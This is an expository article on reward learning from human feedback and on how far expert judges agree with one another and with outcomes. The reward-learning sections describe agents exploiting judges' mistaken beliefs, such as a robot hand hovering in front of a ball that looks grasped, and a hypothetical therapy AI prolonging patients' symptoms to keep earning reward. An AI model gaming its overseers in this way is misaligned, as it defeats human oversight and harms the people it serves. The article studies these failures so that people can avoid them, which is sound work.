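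This is the Bradley–Terry model when the options are two clips and β = 1. When someone gives a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories she could have shown. When someone switches the robot off, she has chosen a run in which it stops at that moment over the run it was about to complete.

What a robot can learn from a person's choice depends on the options she chose from. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a person prefers a path around a rug to a path across it. Both paths end at the goal, so the robot learns about the rug but not about the goal. If she demonstrates the same path instead, the robot also learns about the goal, because she could have taken paths that never reached it. But nobody gives her a list of options when she demonstrates, so the designer has to guess what they were, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

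Grades fit the scheme less neatly, because a judge who marks a clip "bad" isn't really picking the option with the highest reward. Jeon and colleagues treat praise and punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do, so praise means "better than I expected". The same behaviour can therefore earn praise from one judge and punishment from another who expected more.

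### Better than what?

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving game in which a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the run. If the car goes over a cliff, it loses 50 points and the run ends. Suppose the car is at a fork. The cliff road leads to the goal in four moves, and the valley road takes ten but has a coin near the start. At present the car always takes the cliff road, gets through two moves safely, and on the third move goes over the edge half the time.

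A judge sees two clips of two moves each. In one, the car sets off along the cliff road. In the other, it sets off along the valley road and picks up the coin. She could be comparing any of these quantities:

sum of rewards = r₀ + r₁ + …
regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))
improvement = (sum of rewards + Vπ(end)) − Vπ(start)
expected future success = V\*(end)

V\* is the return that the best possible driving would earn from a given point onwards. It is 46 at the fork, 48 after the cliff clip and 42 after the valley clip. Vπ is the average return the car would earn from that point with its present policy, π. It is −3.5 at the fork, −1.5 after the cliff clip and, if the car can manage the valley road, 42 after the valley clip.

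| What the judge compares | Cliff clip | Valley clip | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −1 | Valley |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 5 | Cliff |
| Improvement on the current policy | 0 | 44.5 | Valley |
| Expected future success | 48 | 42 | Cliff |

If the learner assumes the wrong quantity, it will misinterpret an expert's judgements even when they are accurate. Suppose she prefers the cliff clip because it has no regret, but the learner assumes she is comparing sums of rewards. It can explain her choice only by inferring that she likes cliffs or dislikes coins, and it may then seek out cliffs on a map where they lead nowhere. Or suppose she prefers the valley clip because it improves on the car's present driving, but the learner assumes she is comparing regret. It will infer that the valley road is best even for a perfect driver, and the car will keep taking the long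 way round after its steering has improved.

### Regret

Most work on learning from comparisons assumes that people compare sums of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue against this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape incurs a penalty within the clips, so the car that is about to crash has the higher sum of rewards. Most people would presumably prefer the escape, as a model based on regret predicts.

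Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid-based driving task and found that regret predicted them better than the sum of rewards did. Reward functions learned from the preferences using the regret model also led to better policies. They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, whether or not the comparisons are noisy.

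However, to report regret, a judge has to recognise the best available behaviour when she sees it, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that she is less likely to do so where she has less expertise. Regret also depends on the quality of decisions, not on luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has still made a poor decision, so a judge who reports regret should mark it down, whereas a judge who cares about results would rate it highly.

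### Improvement on the current policy

People teaching an agent often grade its progress. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. They told each participant that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples. The dog performed at that level for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

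The first step of that route earned an average of +9.8 when the dog had been bad before, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. No fixed reward function can produce these marks, because one group praised the same action in the same place that the other groups punished.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function,

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

where Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Adding up the advantages along a clip gives the improvement in the driving example. The formula explains why the praise depended on the dog's past, but it doesn't fit all the marks. An alright dog that repeated its usual route had neither improved nor got worse, so its advantage was zero, yet it received the harshest average. Perhaps those participants were annoyed that their training had had no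 effect.

Under this reading, praise fades as the agent improves, because a good action that it already takes every time has an advantage of zero. A learner that treats the marks as rewards could then assign the action no value and unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this with COACH, an algorithm that uses each mark directly to make the action more or less likely. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. The marks are hard to reuse, however, because they mean little without a record of how the agent was behaving at the time.

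### Mistaking value for reward

A judge who looks ahead prefers clips that end in promising places, and a learner that assumes she is adding up rewards will treat those places as rewarding in themselves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflating reward and value. Apart from scale and a constant, the learned reward becomes a mixture,

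r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

with β here standing for the degree of confusion. They prove that in the simplest case the confusion is total. Suppose that the judge always compares two single steps from the same state. The starting state's reward cancels, so her choice depends only on the value of the state that each step leads to. The learner takes this value for reward, and with enough data the reward it learns equals the value function plus a constant.

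Their example shows that even slight confusion can be disastrous. An agent waits in a state with zero reward. When it tries to leave, it succeeds only occasionally, say once in 100 steps. It then passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20, and goes back to waiting. The best policy earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives the stepping stone +1, because the judge was pleased to see the agent get there. Under the learned reward, staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step, whereas going on to the goal earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

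Marklund and colleagues recount something like this in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on professionals' choices between transcripts. Therapists value a patient's first short abstention from a compulsion because it leads to longer ones. An agent that mistook the short abstentions for the goal could keep producing them indefinitely, and would lose its source of reward if the patient recovered. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) finds the same error in inverse reinforcement learning, which treats everything a person values as valued for its own sake.

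Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a remedy, which is to model the judge as comparing

sum of rewards + V(end)

where V is her own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The learner infers both r and V from her choices and trains the agent on r alone. In their illustration, a robot has to reach a treasure on its right, and a judge prefers to see it move left because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around. A learner that assumes regret, and knows the real map, would infer that she wants something on the left. With a separate V, it can attribute her choice to a mistaken belief about the map. The method also works if she really does compare sums of rewards, since V then has nothing to explain. It does have to learn two functions from the same choices.

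The designer can also try to change what the judge reports. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to compare behaviours by either summed reward or regret, and the people's preferences then closely followed the quantity they had been taught. When they had to apply it to a new task, the training failed for one of the two quantities, possibly because it had tired them. Rewording the question also shifted people's answers, but the effect was significant only for some quantities in some settings. Anyone who reuses a set of judgements therefore needs to know how the question was worded, because the wording is part of what the judgements mean.

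### What the judge believes about the agent

Regret measures a clip against perfect behaviour, but the judge may not expect the agent to behave perfectly. *SP3O* takes a middle position and assumes that she watches the agent's present policy and extrapolates from it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace perfect behaviour with the policy she imagines the agent following, so she prefers the clip with the larger sum of advantages under that policy. In the driving example, she would choose the cliff road if she trusts the car and the valley road otherwise.

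Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people judge this way by showing some participants a video of a simulated car driving faultlessly and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared the same pairs of clips, all of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. Participants who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the faultless driving (p = 0.015), counting only answers given with extremely high confidence. The effect was small, with 46 people in each group, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video.

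These beliefs affect what the agent learns. In a simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that never moved at random earned 7.9 on average when the simulated judge knew this, but 3.5 when the judge thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it lost 7.4 with a judge who knew this and 8.5 with a judge who assumed perfect control, because with the second judge it had learned to walk close to the edge. The correct belief wasn't always best. With 10% random moves, the agent earned 3.1 with a judge who assumed no moves were random and 1.5 with a judge who assumed the correct rate.

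Dandekar and colleagues conclude that the judge should ideally have in mind the best policy the agent could reach after training on her answers. Since she is unlikely to know what that policy is, they suggest telling her about the agent's limitations or showing her its latest behaviour as training proceeds. But judgements tailored to a clumsy agent may be too cautious for a more capable one.

### What the judge believes happened

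The judge may also be wrong about what happened in the clip. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked from the camera's angle as if it were holding it, and people approved. If the learner treats their approval as a judgement of what the hand actually did, it will reward hovering in front of the ball, and the agent can exploit this.

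Lang and Forré separate the two with a pair of sums over features:

true return = Σ (how far the feature is present) × (its reward)
judge's score = Σ (how far she believes it is present) × (its reward)

Suppose the only feature is whether the hand holds the ball. The judge gives a clip a score of 8 because she believes the hand is holding the ball, but the hand is empty. Although her score is wrong for this clip, a learner given both the score and her belief can infer that she values holding the ball at 8 and that the clip should score 0.

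This works only if her beliefs vary enough across the clips. If the camera never shows the underside of the ball, and she always assumes that it is undamaged, the learner can't work out how much she minds damage, however many scores she gives. Lang and Forré prove that the true return can be recovered if her beliefs span every combination of features that can occur. The learner also has to know what she believed about each clip, or at least have a model flexible enough to represent it. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their theoretical paper doesn't test the idea.

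## How far do experts agree with themselves and with one another?

Judges can give the same recording different scores because they compare it with different things, or because they believe different things about the agent or what it did. Without a recorded outcome, a researcher can't tell which judge is right but can still measure how reliable they are.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two judges agree is easy to understand but can be high by chance. Two judges who each pass 90% of grasps at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore usually report statistics that account for chance, or for how much the behaviour varies.

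The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the behaviour, as opposed to the judging. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model in which each score is a sum:

score = μ + r + c + v

Here μ is the overall average, r is how far this piece of behaviour stands above or below it, c is how high or low this judge tends to score, and v is everything else. Writing σr², σc² and σv² for the variances of the last three parts, there are two versions of the correlation:

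agreement = σr² / (σr² + σc² + σv²)
consistency = σr² / (σr² + σv²)

The agreement version of the intraclass correlation is lower when a panel mixes harsh and lenient judges, while the consistency version is unaffected. Statisticians call μ + r, the mean rating plus a grasp's own deviation from it, the "true score", but if every judge makes the same mistake about a grasp, the mistake becomes part of r and raises the correlation.

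Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For numerical scores, Dₒ is the average squared difference between scores given to the same behaviour, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, regardless of judge or behaviour. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It works for any number of judges and can be computed when some scores are missing.

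Suppose that two judges score three grasps:

| | Grasp 1 | Grasp 2 | Grasp 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge B | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The two judges rank the grasps identically and agree on the gaps between them, so the consistency correlation is 1. The agreement correlation is only 0.18, because the variance between grasps is 1 and the variance between judges is 4.5. The judges are always 3 points apart, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 3² = 9. Two scores picked at random from the table have an average squared difference of 7, so alpha is 1 − 9/7, or about −0.29.

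Whether this kind of disagreement matters depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that a constant difference between raters of attractiveness does little harm when someone is picking the top-ranked faces, but matters when they are picking every face above a fixed score. A reward learner that pools the raw scores of Judges A and B has to fit a three-point gap that doesn't reflect any difference between the grasps. It can avoid this by fitting a separate baseline for each judge, or by comparing only scores from the same judge.

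### How averaging helps

Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the variance between grasps as it was and divides the rest by k. If the correlation for one judge is ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation for the average of k judges:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the ratings of two individual judges correlate at 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.67 between the average ratings of two pairs of judges, and 0.8 between those of two groups of four. The formula assumes that the extra judges resemble the original ones and that their errors are independent.

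If a panel is large enough, its average ratings can be highly reliable even when its members agree only slightly. High reliability means that another panel of the same size, drawn from the same profession, would produce nearly the same averages.

### Level, pattern and occasion

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) divides disagreement by its source. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise arises because judges rank cases differently, as when one is hard on repeat offenders and another on people who harm the vulnerable. Occasion noise arises because the same judge may decide the same case differently when she is tired or in a bad mood.

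Judges A and B above differ only in level. A third judge who gave the grasps 8, 7 and 6 would have the same average as Judge A but the opposite ranking, so they would differ only in pattern. If Judge A came back a week later and gave 7, 6 and 8, that would be occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to radiotherapy, gives its equation for combining them:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

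with occasion noise counted as part of pattern noise. In radiotherapy, an oncologist who always outlines a larger area to treat than her colleagues do contributes level noise.

In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. They say that pattern noise is often the largest source of noise. Ratings of parents playing with their children in *Video feedback compared to treatment as usual* are consistent with this. The variance due to some raters being harsher than others was 23, while the residual variance was 140. Removing the differences in harshness would have raised the intraclass correlation only from 0.461 to 0.499.

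Some of these terms can be either noise or bias, depending on whether the judgements come from many judges or one. For a court system that assigns judges at random, a judge's harshness is noise, and averaging over more judges reduces it. For a robot that learns from one judge, the same harshness is a bias, and so are her lasting likes and dislikes. Only occasion noise averages out when one judge answers repeatedly, and measuring it requires asking her about the same case at least twice. If each judge scores each case only once, v includes both occasion noise and lasting differences in ranking, and the two cannot be separated.

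### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether experts agree about the behaviour of AI systems in mental health, where mistakes can kill. They wrote messages from fictional people, varying how severe their problems were and how openly they described them. One heavy drinker says his hangovers are killing him, while another mentions only that his after-work routine has become more elaborate. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages.

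Three certified psychiatrists, with four, thirteen and eight years' clinical experience, rated all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors. They began with a 90-minute calibration session, in which they went through the scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written what, and produced 8,640 ratings. Jafari and colleagues used the agreement version of the intraclass correlation:

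| Factor | Correlation, one psychiatrist | Correlation, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
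| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

By the convention they follow, a correlation below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Every figure for a single psychiatrist is poor. The pooled figures can be checked with the Spearman–Brown formula, which for three psychiatrists gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807 / 1.538 ≈ 0.525. Eight psychiatrists would reach 0.746, so it would take nine to pass 0.75. For the boundaries factor alone, it would take 32.

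Low correlations don't necessarily mean large disagreements. Jafari and colleagues also report the average distance of the ratings from their mean (the mean absolute deviation), which was about half a point for most kinds of response. The correlations are low partly because the psychiatrists saw little difference in quality between the responses. If the variance in quality had been about eight times as large, equally noisy ratings from the same psychiatrists would have had a pooled correlation of 0.75. Adding some very bad responses to the set would therefore have raised the correlation, even though the psychiatrists' judgement would have been no better. But a developer choosing between two decent responses needs judges who can tell them apart, and these psychiatrists mostly didn't agree on such differences.

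Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous subjects. The mean absolute deviation was 0.602 for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations and 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and differ over how directive an AI should be. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256) but small, about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

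### How much of it was level?

Psychiatrist A was the most generous. Averaged over the six factors that don't concern harm, A gave 4.14, B gave 3.70 and C gave 3.27. Harm is left out because the paper describes its scale in two opposite ways. Under the rubric, a response with no foreseeable harm gets a 5, but in the discussion of the results, high scores mean more harm. C's harm scores were the highest of the three, so C was either the least worried about harm or the most worried, depending on which description is right.

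The widest gap was on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the AI's limits and advises professional help. Expert A's scores averaged 3.82 and expert C's averaged 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

As the grasp example shows, alpha can fall below zero just because judges differ in how high they score overall. So the negative alpha on this factor doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. C gave 92% of responses a 2, so C could hardly have reversed anyone's ranking. For the same reason, C's scores provide almost no information about which responses are better, and adjusting for harshness can't fix that.

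Some of the disagreement does go beyond level. The correlation between a psychiatrist's empathy scores and boundaries scores was 0.90 for B but 0.40 for A, so a warm response tended to get credit for good boundaries from B much more than from A. (It was 0.05 for C, as one would expect when one of the two scores barely moves.)

### Three clinical outlooks

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes about how they had made their decisions. Psychiatrist A began every rating by asking whether the response could hurt someone. If it couldn't, A generally passed it, even if it offered little help. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and could fail a safe response for being so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. C emphasised culture and circumstances, and pointed out that a response suited to one community might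 be completely wrong for another.

The interviews also explain C's row of 2s. C gave a high boundaries score only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. C thought the reminder essential because an AI can't know how isolated a user is or whom they might consult. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

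Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a matter of principle and that further calibration wouldn't resolve it. They argue that one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that long discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgement. B told them there was "no blood test for a good response".

The conclusion is plausible for boundaries, but the rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. It gives a 4 for a clear statement of the AI's role plus a recommendation of professional care where warranted, and a 2 for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither description, so A had to round up and C had to round down. If the rubric had scored the disclaimer and the overstepping separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed about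 what each response contained and disagreed only about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

The evidence for the other factors is weaker. Each outlook belongs to one person, so the study can't show whether it reflects a school of thought or a personal habit, and the psychiatrists explained their ratings after making them. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so some of what looks like principle could be occasion noise. Psychiatrists also disagree when they diagnose patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

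### The same judge on another occasion

A wine competition is a good place to measure occasion noise, because the judges taste blind and the organisers can pour the same wine more than once. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, did this for four years with 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four received 30 glasses, three of them poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept all their scores for a repeated wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

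In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson later proposed that a judge should need a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 to be called an expert. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. Fewer than 30% of the judges in his own study and a similar one by other researchers would have met this standard.

Pathologists agree with their own earlier diagnoses much more often when the answer is clear. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* quotes figures for pathologists who re-read breast biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells that haven't spread beyond the milk duct), but for only 53% of cases of atypia, where the cells are abnormal but not cancerous.

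Those figures are very close to the agreement between pathologists. In a 2015 study, Joann Elmore and colleagues compared the diagnoses of 115 US pathologists, who each read 60 breast biopsies, with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus on 96% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ and 48% of cases of atypia. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, since one is with a panel and the other with the pathologist's own earlier diagnosis. But if a pathologist disagrees with herself almost as often as with the specialists, the disagreements probably come from slides near the boundary between diagnoses, which she classifies differently each time, rather than from a different view of what atypia is.

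If so, asking the same pathologist several times would help. Psychiatrist C would presumably give the same answer if asked again about disclaimers, and a learner would need a way to handle that.

### Panels, committees and graders

Groups of judges can reach very different verdicts even when each group has discussed its cases. At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, the organisers sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference rejects most submissions, so even two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on only 37.5%.

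Wine competitions show less agreement. Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, looked at 2,440 wines that had each entered more than three competitions. Of these, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of the gold medallists also won nothing at another competition. The 84% somewhat overstates the disagreement, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to be passed over. Hodgson's stronger evidence is that winning gold at one competition didn't change a wine's chances of winning gold at another.

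Professionals who grade AI work fall somewhere in between. For GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, experienced people from 44 occupations compared AI systems' work products with those of human professionals in the same job. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An automated grader agreed with the humans 66% of the time, only about five percentage points less than the humans agreed with each other.

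Disagreement of this size also affects which AI system appears to be better. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found substantial level and pattern noise in the human labels of two common-sense tests. The noise was enough to change the estimated performance of both people and systems such as ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

### What predicts high agreement

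How far experts agree depends at least as much on what they are asked as on who they are. *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers* compared three evaluations by pathologists of the same 405 breast tumours. Pairwise agreement was 97.3% on whether the tumour had oestrogen receptors, which show up as a stain on the slide, but 74.8% on the tumour's overall grade, which combines several judgements of how abnormal the tissue looks. Corrected for chance, the figures are 0.92 and 0.58.

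Raters agree more easily still when they measure a distance. In *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of medial elbow joint space width*, seven raters measured the gap in the elbow joint on ultrasound images. Two had more than five years' experience and two had less than two. Their intraclass correlation was 0.872, even though one rater's measurements averaged 0.38 mm above the group's and another's averaged 0.28 mm below, on a gap of about 3 mm. The correlation was high because the gap varied more from elbow to elbow than the measurements did from rater to rater.

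Experts also agree more when there are fewer categories. The tumour readers agreed in 96.6% of cases on whether the tumour was positive or negative for a protein called HER2. When pathologists in *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer* graded the same protein on a four-step scale in 201 patients, they all gave the same grade in only 49.3%. Requiring everyone to agree is a stricter test than agreement between pairs, so the comparison is rough, but a finer scale has more boundaries for a case to fall near. A judge who marks out of ten has the same problem, and the extra precision may be mostly noise.

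Experts agree most about extreme cases. Concordance on HER2 was highest, at 73.5%, for tumours in the top category. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* found that general pathologists agreed well with a breast specialist about high-grade carcinoma in situ, but poorly about some borderline lesions. The wine judges' greater consistency about what they disliked may be another example. A judge's scores are therefore likely to be most reliable early in a reward learner's training, when most attempts fail outright. They become less reliable as the agent improves and the remaining differences get finer.

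Agreement also varies from one set of cases to another. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, single ratings of essays in the test data had intraclass correlations between 0.24 and 0.77, depending on the essay topic. On boundaries, the psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5's responses, with a mean absolute deviation of 0.921, compared with 0.758 for Grok-4, the next highest. A developer who measures her judges' reliability on one model's output would therefore need to measure it again on another model's.

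Discussion and training have a less certain effect. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the danger that various infections posed to the sihek, a kingfisher being returned to the wild, then discussed their estimates and estimated again. Disagreement increased on nine quantities, decreased on seven and stayed the same on four. *Teaching raters to see*, a small pilot that trained raters of health professions students in stages, reports high agreement among the trainees (an intraclass correlation of 0.81) but lower agreement with the expert whose ratings served as the standard (0.62). The gap could be due to chance with so few participants, but it is what one would expect if people who train together learn one another's habits as well as the expert's.

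## How accurate are experts where an outcome can check them?

To check whether judges who agree are also accurate, a researcher needs evidence the judges did not influence, such as a patient's recovery or a force sensor reading.

Poor agreement limits how accurate they can be. Split a score into t, the part that other judges would repeat, and e, an error unrelated to the outcome. If ρ is the reliability of the scores, then

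correlation of score with outcome = √ρ × (correlation of t with outcome) ≤ √ρ

Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists rate AI responses for correctness, and a single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.204. The expected correlation between a randomly chosen psychiatrist's ratings and any later record of which responses were correct is therefore at most √0.204 ≈ 0.45. Better agreement among psychiatrists would raise that limit but wouldn't guarantee accuracy.

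### Surgeons' ratings and patients' complications

The best evidence that experts can judge behaviour accurately comes from surgery. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013), 20 surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation for obesity. At least ten fellow surgeons, who didn't know whose work they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5 on several aspects of technique. The researchers compared the average ratings, which ran from 2.6 to 4.8, with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for each patient's risk.

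Complications followed 14.5% of operations by surgeons in the bottom quarter of the ratings and 5.2% of those by surgeons in the top quarter. The bottom quarter also reoperated about twice as often (3.4% against 1.6%) and took longer per operation (137 minutes against 98). Their patients died more often too (0.26% against 0.05%), but that comparison rests on few deaths, since even the higher rate would mean only 27 across the whole registry.

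This result is impressive given that each surgeon was rated on a single video they had chosen themselves. But a quarter of 20 surgeons is only five people, and the ratings were averages over ten or more judges, so they give little evidence of how accurate one judge would be. The study also tested something slightly different from what a reward learner needs. In reinforcement learning terms, a score for one trajectory predicted the average result of the policy that produced it. This doesn't show that the judges could tell which of a surgeon's operations had gone well.

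A few small studies have compared the rating of an operation with the same patient's result. *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) pooled seven studies, including three of this kind, with 46, 61 and 133 patients. In the smallest, higher-rated prostate operations went with better bladder control three months later. One surgeon did all 46 operations, so differences between surgeons or hospitals can't explain the result. Three of the other studies rated surgeons and counted their reoperations. When these three were combined, the odds of a reoperation were less than half as high for top-rated surgeons as for bottom-rated ones (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.83). The links with deaths, infections and readmissions weren't statistically significant.

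Surgeons' ratings for one operation don't always predict their results in another. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal that had published the Michigan study, noted that the technique for gastric bypass is fairly standard and expressed doubt that the finding would hold elsewhere. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) then compared 20 surgeons' bypass ratings with their results in sleeve gastrectomy, a related but easier operation. The complication rates were 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. The top quarter also performed more than twice as many obesity operations a year, so practice may explain the original result. It may have given surgeons the ease that their peers rated highly, and also prevented complications in ways that no video shows. However, among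 17 surgeons in Illinois, those with higher ratings for colon surgery had fewer complications across all their operations.

Even ratings of the sleeve operation itself gave mixed results. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) reports no significant correlation between ratings of 25 surgeons and overall complications, although the top quarter reoperated on 0.24% of patients and the bottom quarter on 0.92%. Peers' ratings of whether the technique was optimal tracked complications better. *Peer Assessment of Operative Videos with Sleeve Gastrectomy* reports surgical complications in 1.54% of patients for the top quarter and 2.75% for the bottom. The change of question may not explain the improvement, because the overall figure also includes medical complications such as pneumonia. Pneumonia depends on much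 that happens outside the operating theatre, so a judge of technique has little chance of predicting it.

Most rating scales for surgery have never been tested against patients' outcomes. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 studies of video ratings, only 12 of which compared the ratings with outcomes. Eleven of the 12 found a positive link. Many of the other studies checked the ratings against the surgeon's experience, another rating scale or the opinion of more experts.

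### Professionals against formulas

Experts are much less accurate at predicting what will happen to a person. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of a formula that used some of the same information. The formula was at least as accurate in every study, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

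In one study, counsellors predicted students' first-year college grades from aptitude scores, school grades, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about each student's home life and hobbies, and an interview. A formula that used only one aptitude score and the school grades was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. In another study, psychiatrists predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. They correctly identified 49% of those who would not improve, while a scale that added up 30 ratings identified 85%. Staff at the hospital decided afterwards who had improved, which probably made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

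Later studies found much the same. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found formulas about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. By Grove and Meehl's count of the 136 studies in that analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the professional was clearly more accurate in eight. The professionals always had at least as much information as the formula, and often more. Their experience made little or no difference.

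A judge of behaviour has an easier job than these professionals had, because she sees the performance itself, while the counsellors had to predict the year ahead. Many of the electroshock scale's 30 items were themselves impressions that psychiatrists had formed in an interview, and the scale's advantage came from how it combined them. That gives some support to asking experts about separate features of behaviour and combining their answers with a regression. However, researchers could choose the items and weights for such formulas using earlier findings about outcomes. A reward learner usually has only the expert's own scores, and this evidence doesn't show whether a formula fitted to those can outdo her.

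### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 political and economic experts, then published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, and hardly better than well-read people from outside the field.

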